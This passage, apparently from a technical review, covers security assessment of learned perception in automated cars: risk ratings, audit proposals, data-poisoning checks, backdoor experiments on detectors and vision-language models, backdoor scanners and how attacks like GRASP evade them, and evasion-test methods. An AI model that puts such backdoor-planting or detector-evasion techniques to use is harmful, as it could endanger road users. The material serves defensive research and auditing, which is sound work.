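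The ratings also ignore whether the car would detect the attack, an omission that Ud din and Ahmed address. They simulated a lane-keeping system and an attacker who falsifies one of the measurements on the car's internal network while keeping it plausible. The attack used only recorded network traffic, and it pushed the vehicle 1.25 metres off its intended path, out of its lane, for about nine seconds. Seven detectors monitored the network or the system's measurements. The researchers set each one to raise false alarms about 1% of the time in normal driving, and none flagged more than 2.4% of measurements during the attack.

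Ud din and Ahmed then compared this attack with a version that required confidential design data. Both had almost the same effect on the car, but the attack that didn't need the data scored 8 points instead of 21, so its feasibility was high rather than low. The two-date example showed a similar change. An analyst who assumes that an effective attack needs confidential information can therefore rate its feasibility two levels too low.

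They also rated four cruder attacks, such as replaying old measurements. For each of these, the best monitor raised the alarm on 66% to 100% of measurements. The standard's method nevertheless gives all four the same risk value as the stealthy attack, namely 5. The researchers propose to include detection by extending one of the standard's formulas:

R = 1 + I · F · E

I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of attacked measurements that even the best monitor misses. For a severe and highly feasible attack, I · F is 4. The stealthy attack has an E of about 0.98, so its risk value is 4.91. Replay has an E of 0.21, so its risk value drops to 1.83.

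This separates attacks that the ordinary rating treats as equal, but the formula has weaknesses. An alarm helps only if the car or a person reacts before the crash, and E does not include the time of the first alarm. One early alarm might be enough to stop the car safely, but alarms that start after it has left the lane would be useless, however many there are. The discount also lasts only until attackers find a way around the monitor, as they have with many defences of image models. The experiment used a simulated 380 kg vehicle at 20 km/h, and the attack targeted network messages rather than a learned perception model. The point about the rating method does not depend on those details, because none of the five factors accounts for detection. For a sign recogniser, a sensible analyst would record two risk values, one with the monitor working and one with the attacker evading it.

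### How much evidence an attack has behind it

Researchers publish far more attacks than a manufacturer could rate carefully. Fernández Llorca et al. suggest sorting them by how close the evidence comes to a car on the road. Their four levels of concreteness are:

- Level I: someone has demonstrated the weakness on a type of AI that vehicles use, but in an unrelated task such as face detection.
- Level II: the demonstration involves a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs.
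- Level III: experiments also show the weakness in a vehicle or a similar test platform under safe conditions.
- Level IV: there is a report of it affecting a vehicle on the road.

Most of the attacks tabulated in the review are at level II. Only one of the poisoning and backdoor attacks reaches level III, a backdoor in lane detection that its developers tried on a small test vehicle. According to the review, no poisoning incident is known in practice, and the real events it lists at or near level IV were probably not attacks. Many of the reports in BSI's figures for vehicle cybersecurity in general also come from research. heise online (2025) reported that BSI evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from February 2024 to March 2025, and that 46 of the 59 it classified came from security analyses or research.

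The levels help assessors question a feasibility rating. A level II result shows that an attack works on a model, often with digitally altered pictures. Most published sign-hiding attacks failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on commercial cars, which is a good reason not to copy a laboratory success rate straight into a TARA. A manufacturer worried by a level II result could try the attack on its own car, which would usually cost much less than changing the model.

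A low level does not mean that an attack is difficult or harmless. A weakness can first turn up at level III or IV, before anyone has studied it. The lack of level IV reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a crash investigator may mistake an altered sign for a worn one and cannot check the image later if the car did not store it. In the two-date example, the public tool greatly changes the attack's feasibility but does not alone change its level, so an analyst needs to consider both feasibility and level. Kathrin Grosse and Alexandre Alahi, two of the review's authors, have also written a qualitative risk assessment of autonomous vehicles that considers the exposure and severity of attacks on the vehicles' AI.

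### A proposed audit for learned components

Once a manufacturer has chosen which threats to assess, someone has to examine the model. Fernández Llorca et al. propose a three-part audit. The auditor first checks the design, including how the developers used their data, which defences they chose and why. If a defence comes with a mathematical guarantee, the auditor checks whether the guarantee covers anything relevant to the car. The auditor then tests how robust the model is within the system, and finally whether the defences work.

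The review gives some threats higher priority than others. It recommends checking any production model for backdoors, because a model with a backdoor still performs well in ordinary tests. Poisoning that ruins accuracy is less likely to reach production, since the developers would probably notice it. A model that might reveal users' personal data needs a thorough privacy audit. Protecting the model from being copied is the company's own concern, so an outside audit of that protection can remain optional. The reviewers also see value in setting up evasion tests now, which auditors can extend if attacks become more common in practice.

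The auditor would get full access to the model, including its weights, even though a real attacker probably would not have them. In the example TARA above, by contrast, the manufacturer gets up to seven points for secrecy. These points are an estimate of how many people could carry out an attack, while the audit measures what happens if someone can. If the weights leak, the feasibility rating becomes wrong but the audit result remains valid. However, the manufacturer must trust an outside organisation with its most valuable secrets.

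Auditors also have to decide what an attacker may change. Researchers often set a mathematical limit on the size of the change, such as tiny alterations to every pixel or large alterations to a few, which is closer to the effect of a sticker. The review finds no scientific consensus on which limits suit automated cars, so two competent auditors could report very different adversarial accuracies for the same recogniser. Auditors should test both attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "yield", and attacks that succeed with any answer other than "stop".

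How to audit a system with several models is also unsettled. One option is to test each model alone and then in larger and larger combinations, as engineers do with conventional vehicle software. The other is to attack the complete system and look at individual models only when it fails. Testing the complete system avoids spending weeks on errors that a map or another sensor would correct. However, a weak model may pass because another part compensates for it, and a later update to that part could expose the weakness.

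The audit report would give the reasons for the chosen attacks, their settings, and the model's accuracy with and without them. It would also include simple checks that the attacks were working. Attacks should succeed more often when the auditor allows larger changes to the image, and very large changes should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. If this does not happen, the test is probably faulty, and a good result is only weak evidence that the model can resist attack.

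Fernández Llorca et al. want an audit before deployment and another after a significant model update or an advance in attack techniques, such as the public tool in the two-date example. They also want the tests kept secret so that developers cannot tune a model to pass them, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests were any good.

### From BSI's trial audit to a guideline

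BSI and ZF tried to turn such ideas into specific requirements in the AIMobilityAuditPrep project, which ended in 2022. With TÜViT, they wrote 50 requirements on topics such as performance, robustness, monitoring and documentation. To match the requirements to the level of danger, they used the safety classes from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in cars. These classes run from A to D and depend on how often a hazard arises, how well people can control it and how badly it could injure them.

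Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten vehicle functions to choose one for a trial. They rated each function's relevance to safety, how complicated it would be to audit, how realistic an attack on it was, what resources the trial would need, and how far the results would carry over to other functions. They ruled out route planning because it had no direct relevance to safety and a direct attack on its AI seemed unrealistic. Lane keeping, detection of road users and a traffic-sign assistant remained. They chose the traffic-sign assistant because it was the simplest to test, although it was the least relevant to safety of the three. That is sensible for a first trial, but a manufacturer that chose its assessments this way would concentrate on the components that need them least.

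The trial applied three requirements to a sign classifier that the team had trained itself:

- Performance had to stay acceptable in a worst case. The team set the pass mark at 90% accuracy. The classifier reached about 79% in simulated heavy rain and about 21% under a digital evasion attack, so it failed both times.
- The training, validation and test data had to be independent. The auditors checked the documents, code and data sets, and the classifier passed.
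- The model's decisions had to be explainable. The auditors looked at maps of the image areas that influenced the output, for 60 pictures of each type of sign. The influential areas lay in the centre of the picture, where the sign was, and the classifier passed.

Whether the classifier meets the first requirement depends on the 90% threshold, which the team chose only as an illustration. With a threshold of 75%, the same classifier would have passed in the rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues wrote that domain experts would have to justify the threshold for a real car. A TARA does not supply it, since a risk value of 5 indicates that an attack deserves attention but not what adversarial accuracy would be enough.

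The team wanted to develop the requirements into a formal technical guideline. The trade site B2B Cyber Security reported that a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to work out concrete test criteria and recommendations. At an ENISA conference in June 2023, BSI's Arndt von Twickel presented a plan for modular guidelines (von Twickel, 2023, in *Towards Secure AI Systems*).

In January 2025, BSI submitted a technical guideline, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), and a companion document to the UN working party on automated vehicles. The guideline's title suggests a procedure for working out requirements for a given system rather than one fixed list for all cars. The consulting firm ADVISORI describes the outcome of AIMobilityAudit similarly in *Digital attack surfaces in the car*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and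 Connected Vehicles* lists the documents under the agenda item "Artificial Intelligence in vehicles". Submitting a document to the working party does not make it binding, and the guideline's public record gives no status.

BSI has since published a broader draft called A5, with criteria and a method for auditing the trustworthiness of any AI system. It accepted comments until 31 August 2026. The consultancy usd describes the first set of criteria as a baseline that is independent of technology and application. A carmaker that followed the draft would still have to decide which attacks on a sign recogniser to test and how many errors to accept.

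## Checking training data and supplied models

If a threat analysis lists poisoning and backdoors, somebody has to examine the training data and the finished model. Dede and colleagues wanted developers to keep checking that nobody has maliciously altered the data. A developer with one million labelled road images would start with the easiest checks, which cover records, access and signatures, and end with the most difficult, a search of the trained model.

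### Source records, access and signatures

For each image, the developer records the vehicle or simulator it came from, the date and place, who labelled it and who edited it later. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists similar records in its guidance on the EU's AI Act. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer can use these records to find every image from that source and every model trained on those images, though the records don't show whether an image is harmless.

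The next check is to let only a few people edit images and labels, and to log each edit. This makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with the data and leaves a record of what insiders change. But a labelling contractor's employees must be able to enter labels, and a few deliberately wrong ones look like ordinary mistakes.

When a version of the data set is complete, software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if a single pixel or label changes. The developer signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Before each training run, the training software can use the matching public key to confirm that it has exactly the signed data. This check detects any change made after the signing but not earlier ones, such as a poisoned image that was already in the set.

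Auditors can examine this kind of record-keeping fairly well. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) estimated how ready different aspects of AI systems were for an audit. Traceability and risk management were among the most ready, while security needed much more work. The scores were rough and based on the experts' intuition, but the order is plausible, because it's easier to check that a log exists than that a million images are clean. For the same reason, an auditor may be tempted to check only the log.

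### Labels, duplicates and outliers

To audit labels, the developer has several people label the same image independently and checks where they disagree. VDE recommends this redundant labelling. It finds careless errors and a single dishonest labeller, but not the correctly labelled "SHOP" sign from the 2021 study. It also misses the clean-label attack, a related technique described in *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. In this attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some images and leaves their correct labels unchanged.

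Software can also search for nearly identical images. This finds an attacker's repeated copies of one altered picture, as well as test images that were accidentally included in the training set. An attacker can evade this search by using a different scene for each poisoned image.

An outlier search converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content and flags images whose numbers differ greatly from those of others with the same label. It would probably flag a stop sign labelled "speed limit 30", but also a correctly labelled sign half covered by snow. A developer who deleted every outlier would therefore lose some of the rare scenes most needed for training. The search also works badly if there are many similar poisoned images, because they form a group of their own and no longer look unusual.

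In 2025, BSI published QUAIDAL, a draft catalogue for such measurements. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it defines ten quality criteria, including representativeness and diversity, and maps them to 143 metrics and methods. BSI also asks for data that resist manipulation, but the catalogue mainly concerns documentation and data management. A planned European standard, EN 18284, is similar in scope. *Artificial Intelligence*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, mentions metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These properties are worth measuring, but poisoning a hundred images in a million would hardly change any of them.

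### Recorded, simulated and fleet data

Recorded drives come from the developer's own test cars or from a firm it has hired. The developer can keep the original sensor files and check them against each other. The position should match the map, the time should match the daylight, and the lidar should register an object where the camera shows a sign. Someone who later pastes a sign into the camera images would have to alter the other files as well. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker put a real object beside the road before the test car passed.

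A simulator places every object in a scene, so it can label them without human help. *Data Quality as a Development Aspect of Save AI*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), recommends synthetic data for early development because their quality is easier to control, with real data to follow later. Unlike recorded drives, simulated data can also be regenerated to check for tampering. If developers have kept the software version, settings and random seed, they can generate a sample of the images again and compare them with the stored ones. A difference would suggest tampering, unless the simulator's output normally varies slightly between runs.

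But an attacker may tamper with the simulator instead of the images. If someone adds a small mark to the simulator's picture of a "speed limit 80" sign, the mark appears in every scene with that sign, with a consistent label. Generating the scenes again would not reveal the tampering, because it would reproduce the mark. The simulator's code and object library therefore need the same source records, access limits and signatures as the images.

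Customers' cars are the hardest source to protect, because outsiders can contribute to the data without breaking into anything. The attacker in the "SHOP" example only has to put up a sign. A car can sign each report to prove which car sent it and that nobody changed it on the way, but the signature doesn't show whether someone staged the scene. The manufacturer can also cap the number of images from each location. With a cap of ten, an attacker who wants 100 poisoned images in the training set has to prepare at least ten locations, but the manufacturer also loses useful images of junctions that really are difficult.

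Some developers may prefer federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and sends only changes to the model's weights. This protects customers' privacy but prevents the manufacturer from inspecting the images or auditing the labels. Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues summarise a talk on one remedy, clustered federated learning, which compares how similar the participants' data are and has identified malicious participants in experiments. A car whose sensors accurately recorded a staged scene would be harder to detect.

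### How many images to inspect

Nobody can look closely at a million images, so inspectors take a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the images is poisoned and an inspector recognises every poisoned image on sight. One random image is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random images are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one poisoned image is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

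With n = 3,000, this chance is about 95% if p is 0.1%, or 1,000 poisoned images in the million. If p is 0.01%, or 100 images, it falls to about 26%. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p inspections, so the inspector would have to look at about 30,000 images in the second case. At ten seconds per image, that takes 83 hours instead of eight.

Real inspectors miss things. If they recognise each poisoned image only with probability r, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. For 3,000 inspections it gives:

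| Poisoned share | Inspector recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 26% | 14% | 3% |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the inspector has an independent chance of spotting the manipulation in each poisoned image. An attacker will usually repeat the same trick, and an inspector who misses it once will probably miss it again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspector knows the trick and spots every example, and a 50% chance that the inspector spots none. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the chance of detection is then about 48% rather than 78%, and inspecting more images can never raise it above 50%. A second inspector who knows other tricks would help more than inspecting another 3,000 images.

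False alarms also take time to check. If 0.1% of images are poisoned, a sample of 3,000 will contain three poisoned images on average, but an inspector who wrongly suspects 1% of clean images will also report about 30 clean ones.

Inspectors can save a lot of work by choosing which pictures to check. If a set of one million pictures includes 10,000 of stop signs and an attacker has poisoned 100 of those, the poisoned pictures make up 0.01% of the whole set but 1% of the stop signs. An inspector who can recognise the manipulation needs to check only 300 randomly chosen pictures of stop signs for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned picture. Selecting them by label would not be enough, because the attacker may have labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit 30".

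### Poisoning experiments on driving tasks

Researchers usually report the share of training data they altered, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attack success rate, which is how often inputs with the trigger set off the planted behaviour.

*FIGhost*, the work on fluorescent ink, tested two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Under ultraviolet light, the ink appears as a red heart on the sign. The researchers trained the models to overlook a marked sign, to read a blank board as a stop sign, or to mistake another sign for a stop sign. They took 104 photographs of marked signs from five metres away. Across all models and goals, the attack worked on 94% to 100% of them. The detectors' average precision on unmarked signs fell by only 0.14%, so testing accuracy on those signs would not have revealed the backdoor.

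The language models also had to recommend an action for the vehicle, and those with a backdoor recommended stopping at marked signs that did not require it. When the researchers prepared the false answers with a different model from the one under attack, the attack success rate exceeded 79% once more than 4% of the training samples were poisoned.

The researchers fed photographs from a phone into the models rather than testing the attacks in a car. Success dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. The researchers do not consider this a great obstacle, since cars typically act on a sign only after approaching and recognising it. That reasoning is doubtful for the attack that hides a sign, because a car that remembers detected signs might already have read the sign from 30 metres and stop anyway.

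Research on backdoor attacks against lane detection has come closer to real traffic. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports tests on physical vehicles as well as on large data sets. The triggers were traffic cones, according to the overview in *FIGhost*. An inspector would have no reason to object to a cone beside a lane in a training image. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used an image generator to fit the trigger into the road scene and reports a success rate 10.87% higher on average than earlier methods. For lidar, Fernández Llorca et al. list two backdoors in which an added object causes a misclassification, neither of which had been demonstrated in a vehicle.

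*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, a newer kind of component that predicts how the scene ahead will develop so that a planner can react. The trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet. The poisoned model drops the rider from its prediction, so the planner has nothing to swerve around. With this trigger, the attack affected the predicted scene in 92.5% of cases and the planned path in 86.2%. Altering 5% of the training samples was much more effective than altering 2.5%, while the error in ordinary predictions stayed about the same.

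Inputs other than the exact trigger sometimes set off the behaviour. A rider in blue clothes did so in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. A test with many different riders might therefore reveal strange plans even if nobody guesses the exact trigger, but an average over all scenes would hide them. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and a change of language as triggers for a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Because triggers can be imprecise, it also measures how often clean inputs set off the planted answer.

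In most of these experiments, the poisoned share is large by the standards of the sampling calculation. If 1% of the images were poisoned, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But attackers have a reason to poison a smaller share. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a large poisoned share can make a model choose the attacker's answer more often in general, which may reveal the backdoor.

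The share of training data an attacker must poison depends on the model and the method. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a test of general vision-language models, several image triggers worked poorly at 1% and reliably at about 5%, though their effects on ordinary performance varied. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), an attack that poisoned 1% of the data for robot-control models made the robot carry out the attacker's chosen task in 78.2% of cases, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. These rates should not be applied to cars, but a manufacturer that assumes attackers must poison 5% of its data is not accounting for newer methods.

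An assessor also needs to run the same test on a clean model. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports a 93.4% success rate for simply making the robot fail at its task when the trigger is present, but one of the clean models also failed 32.3% of its tasks with the trigger present.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Data checks cannot find a backdoor planted through malicious training code or direct changes to the weights, both of which *SoK* lists as methods of attack. The largest effort to find backdoors in the model itself was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several years of competitions in which research teams had to identify the models with planted backdoors. Two main approaches emerged.

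Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model on any images. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of similar models. In large, complicated models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the wrong answer to the trigger. For a sign recogniser, the tester takes clean images of stop signs and picks a possible wrong answer t, such as "speed limit 30". A program then searches for a small patch δ that gives this answer on as many of the images as possible, by making the following expression small:

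(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), t ) + λ · size(δ)

The first part is low when the model gives the answer t, the second penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between them. Almost any model gives the wrong answer if the patch is big enough. The tester suspects a backdoor if a very small patch makes the model read nearly every stop sign as "speed limit 30", while other wrong answers need much larger patches. A recogniser with 40 types of sign has 1,560 combinations of true and wrong type, so the search can take a long time. One method, K-Arm, concentrates on the combinations where the search progresses fastest and takes 62% to 99% less time than older scanners.

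The competitions scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random model with a backdoor as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, three teams that used trigger inversion scored between 0.61 and 0.93. On object detectors, the best inversion results were 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in 2023. For one set of models that analyse network traffic, the figure was only 0.71.

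Object detectors are the closest of these to a car's perception system. ODSCAN, a backdoor scanner built for object detectors, classified 594 models with an average accuracy of 0.94. Six older scanners, which the researchers had adapted from image classification, averaged 0.61 and needed about 50 hours per model, compared with a few hundred seconds for ODSCAN. A manufacturer that buys a backdoor scanner should therefore ask what kind of model its developers tested it on.

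About half of the 594 models had a backdoor, surely a far higher share than among the models that suppliers deliver to carmakers. Suppose the scanner correctly classifies 94% of infected models and 94% of clean ones, and that one supplied model in 100 has a backdoor. Of 10,000 supplied models, it would flag 94 of the 100 infected ones and 594 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one in seven flagged models would have a backdoor.

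Some of the false alarms point to real weaknesses. Models learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit such a "natural Trojan" without having tampered with the training. The tool Ex-Ray checks whether a suspected trigger only reproduces the ordinary differences between two classes, and it improved the accuracy of one older scanner by 17% to 41%. A carmaker that finds a natural trigger on a stop sign has less reason to accuse its supplier, but the trigger can still make the car misread the sign.

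Trigger inversion fails more seriously when the trigger is not the kind it searches for. Reese and colleagues explain that the method assumes a small, consistent trigger, and that it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same wrong answer or when the trigger looks like normal data. ODSCAN searches only for polygonal patches, which is a reasonable limit because an attacker on the street cannot change the whole scene. It would probably find a coloured square on a sign more easily than a delivery rider used as a trigger. Attackers can also design backdoors to evade the search. The GRASP attack changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, and it got past gradient-based detectors while the backdoor kept working.

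Backdoor triggers that work on real roads may be easier to find than purely digital ones. A theoretical analysis in the same report links detectability to how much a backdoored model differs from a clean one, and this difference grows if slight variations of the trigger also work. A trigger on a real street has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. But the analysis does not give a detection rate for cars.

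Some defences do not search the finished model, and *FIGhost* tested two of them. In the first, the researchers compressed all the images before training the models on them, but the attack still worked at least 96% of the time. The second, called STRIP, blends an input image with others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It lowered the attack's average success by only 2.88%. The researchers did not try trigger inversion, so their results do not show whether a search of the finished model would have found the red heart.

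Each detection method makes its own assumptions about the trigger, so Fernández Llorca et al. suggest that auditors use several. They call backdoor detection an open research question and note that auditors have guidelines for checking whether an evasion test worked, but none for backdoor tests. An auditor could check a scanner by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model and seeing whether the scanner finds it. This would at least reveal a broken scanner, but it would give little evidence of whether the scanner can find other kinds of trigger.

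If the search finds a backdoor, the safest response is to replace the model. FeatureRE, one method in the TrojAI report, reduced the success rate of planted backdoors to 0.26% in its tests without reducing accuracy on benign inputs. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because the defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Buying a model without seeing its data

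A carmaker that buys a sign recogniser usually gets weights and code but no training images. Unlike the approval authority, it can demand only what its contract provides, so it should negotiate access before it chooses a supplier. It could ask for:

- a signed hash of the weights, so that the model it tested is the same one that goes into the car
- a list of all data sources and starting models, with the labelling and cleaning procedures
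- the supplier's own results for label audits, sampling and backdoor scans, including the sample sizes and the number of suspicious items
- full access to the weights, since trigger inversion needs gradients, and a few clean models of the same design for comparison
- the right to send an independent auditor who can inspect the data at the supplier's premises
- notice of any change to the data, the starting model or a subcontractor, and safe storage of old versions for later investigations

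The carmaker can verify the hash and run its own scans and tests. It has to trust the supplier about most of the rest unless the auditor can inspect the supplier directly. Asking for the list of data sources can reveal a careless supplier, who will probably have trouble producing it, but a dishonest supplier can invent one.

The hash proves only that nobody has changed the weights since the supplier signed them. A supplier can unknowingly sign a model that already contained a backdoor when the supplier downloaded it as a starting point. This is close to the situation in *FIGhost*, where the attacker controls the whole training process and uploads the finished model to a public platform. Inspecting the buyer's own data could not reveal the backdoor, because all the poisoned images stayed with the attacker.

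A free model from such a platform often comes with no contract and nobody obliged to answer questions. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it uses. A carmaker can still require components with a severe impact rating to start only from models whose data it can inspect, and accept less certainty for a function that only shows a symbol on the dashboard. Training from scratch avoids the risk of an infected starting model, but it costs more and needs more data, which somebody then has to check.

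### No known poisoning incident, and what that is worth

When Fernández Llorca et al. published their review in July 2025, they knew of no poisoning incident reported in the media or in earlier research. The 2026 papers on driving models discussed here describe experiments, so they neither contradict this finding nor show that it still holds. TrojAI also measured detection on models prepared for its competitions.

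The finding is reasonable evidence that poisoning has not been a common way to attack cars. An attacker who wants to cause a crash has simpler means, and poisoning is slow because the altered data must first get through training, tests and a release. The finding is much weaker evidence that no car on the road contains a backdoor, because a dormant backdoor causes no incidents. If somebody did use one, investigators could mistake the crash for an ordinary recognition error, since few people outside the manufacturer have both the exact weights and the training data.

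In a risk rating, the lack of incidents justifies a modest estimate of how often attackers try poisoning, but not a low impact rating, since one poisoned release can reach every car that installs it. Source records and signatures take little effort and also help with ordinary data errors, so they are worth having even if no one attempts an attack.

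## Testing against malicious inputs

A sticker can fool a sign recogniser even if the developer trained it on clean data and found no backdoor in it. To find out how easily this happens, a tester attacks the finished model. The same model can look very weak or very strong, depending on how the tester sets up the attack.

### Choices that shape the result

The tester first decides how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the tester has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box test, the tester sees only inputs and outputs, or prepares the attack on a substitute model. Grey-box tests fall in between. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers and found that two-thirds of the attacks assumed white-box access and only 9.3% were black-box. White-box tests are better for finding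 weaknesses, while black-box tests are better for estimating what an outsider could do.

A digital attack alters the numbers that reach the model, which on the road would require access to the car's computers. A physical attack alters the scene or shines light at a sensor. Researchers often imitate physical attacks by inserting an altered object into a simulated or recorded scene, which is cheaper but less realistic than a physical test.

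The tester also chooses a sensor to attack. Of the perception work that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 60% concerned cameras and 21.5% lidar. Attacks can also reach a car through radar, satellite positioning or messages from other vehicles.

Finally, the tester chooses the level at which to measure an attack's success. *AD²* (2026) distinguishes several. A model-level test compares one model's output with the correct answer. An open-loop test of the whole system runs the driving software on recorded drives, which its outputs cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the software controls a car, so each mistake affects its later inputs. The test can use a simulated car, a real one, or a combination of simulated and real parts. For example, the test platform *MetAdv* (2025) supports tests with only the software, with the car's hardware, and with a real vehicle connected to a simulated scene.

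In a small model-level demonstration within their 2021 study, Dede and colleagues trained their own sign detector on German road scenes and attacked it in two ways. The first attack digitally made small changes to the pixels of a scene containing two signs. The detector then reported more than 100 signs with high confidence, which could slow down the car's software or make it ignore the real signs. The second attack changed only a sticker-like area on a "keep right" sign, and the detector read the sign as "priority road". These examples illustrate the problem but don't show how often the attacks would work or what a car would do.

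### Searching for the worst change

Most evasion tests are a search for the permitted change that makes the model's error as large as possible. In the notation used for training, the tester looks for

max over δ in S of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y )

S is the set of changes the tester allows, for example "no pixel changes by more than 3%" or "anything within a patch of a given size". The search usually follows the gradient, which indicates how small changes to the pixels affect the loss. The search changes the image slightly in a direction that increases the loss, brings the change back within S if necessary, and repeats this many times.

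For a physical attack, the search maximises an average over many conditions:

max over δ in S of the average over t in T of ℓ( f( A(x, δ, t); θ ), y )

T is a set of conditions such as distances and angles, and A(x, δ, t) is the image of the altered object under condition t. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used a version that maximises the probability of a chosen wrong answer, such as "stop sign".

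Finding a harmful change proves that the weakness exists, but a search that finds none does not rule it out. The largest error found can be much smaller than the largest error possible. The search may get stuck at a point where every small step weakens the attack, even though a very different pattern would succeed. The gradient may be misleading, as it was with many of the defences that attackers later broke. The tester may also have chosen too narrow a set S.

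Even many searches can miss a harmful change. If each search has a 1% chance of finding it, a hundred independent searches would all miss it about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and attackers can send pulses of their own to create false points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) first tested the perception software of Baidu's driving system Apollo by replaying existing spoofing patterns. None of the several variations tried produced a false obstacle. According to Shen and colleagues, the same work then fooled the detector by carefully choosing the positions of the false points. A tester who had stopped after the replayed patterns might have called the software robust.

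### What the attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal, so it depends on which attempts count and what the goal is. Suppose a recogniser labels 980 of 1,000 sign images correctly, but only 410 under attack. If the tester counts only images that were labelled correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded on 570 of 980, or 58%, assuming it did not accidentally correct any of the other 20. If the goal was to make the model label the images "speed limit 30", and it did so for 196 of the 980, the success rate is only 20%.

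The success rate of a sign-hiding attack can change completely with distance. Wang and colleagues, who ran the tests on commercial cars, also tested three published sign-hiding methods (RP2, SIB and FTE) on research models, using printed signs outdoors and full access to the models. The table gives the share of camera frames in which each method hid the stop sign.

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
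|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate for a whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames at under 5 metres but in 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, so someone could easily report a flattering or an alarming figure by choosing the distance. The columns cannot be used to rank the methods, because each method was tested on a different model.

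The last row allows for cars that remember detected signs, from which an attack has to hide the sign throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues estimate its success as

Π fᵢ^( d / (n·v·t) )

The distance d over which the model can normally detect the sign is divided into n stretches, and fᵢ is the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch i. The car's speed is v, and t is the time it needs to register a sign. For FTE, with t set to one second, the formula gives a success rate of about 4% at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 10% at 35 mph (56 km/h). The rate rises with speed because a faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign. The figures in the table are averages over several speeds and values of t. The formula treats each chance as independent, so the real success rate may be higher if the same glare or shadow affects the whole approach.

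Sign memory has the opposite effect on attacks that create a false sign. The SIB researchers designed both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. In single frames, on the model it was made for, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the false sign. Over a whole approach, however, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for the false sign.

The number of frames matters even without a permanent memory. Most driving software has a tracker, which follows an object from frame to frame and continues to track it for a while if the detector misses it. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack that fools a detector in 98% of frames may still fail to affect tracking. Some papers report the success rate in the best run of consecutive frames, which makes an attack look stronger than an average over all frames would.

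Light and angle are harder to summarise because fewer papers report them separately. Wang and colleagues consider light one of the most critical factors, so they tested only on sunny afternoons and checked the brightness with a meter. Their runs are therefore comparable with each other but provide little evidence about dusk or rain. Angle was decisive in *Dynamic Deception*, where two pedestrians each wore half of a pattern. The halves had to line up from the camera's viewpoint, and they did not when the two people were placed side by side.

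### Adversarial training

If a test finds a weakness, developers can respond with adversarial training, which puts the tester's search inside the training objective:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over δ in S of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ )

The inner part searches for the most harmful permitted change to each training image. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite that change. If the inner search takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

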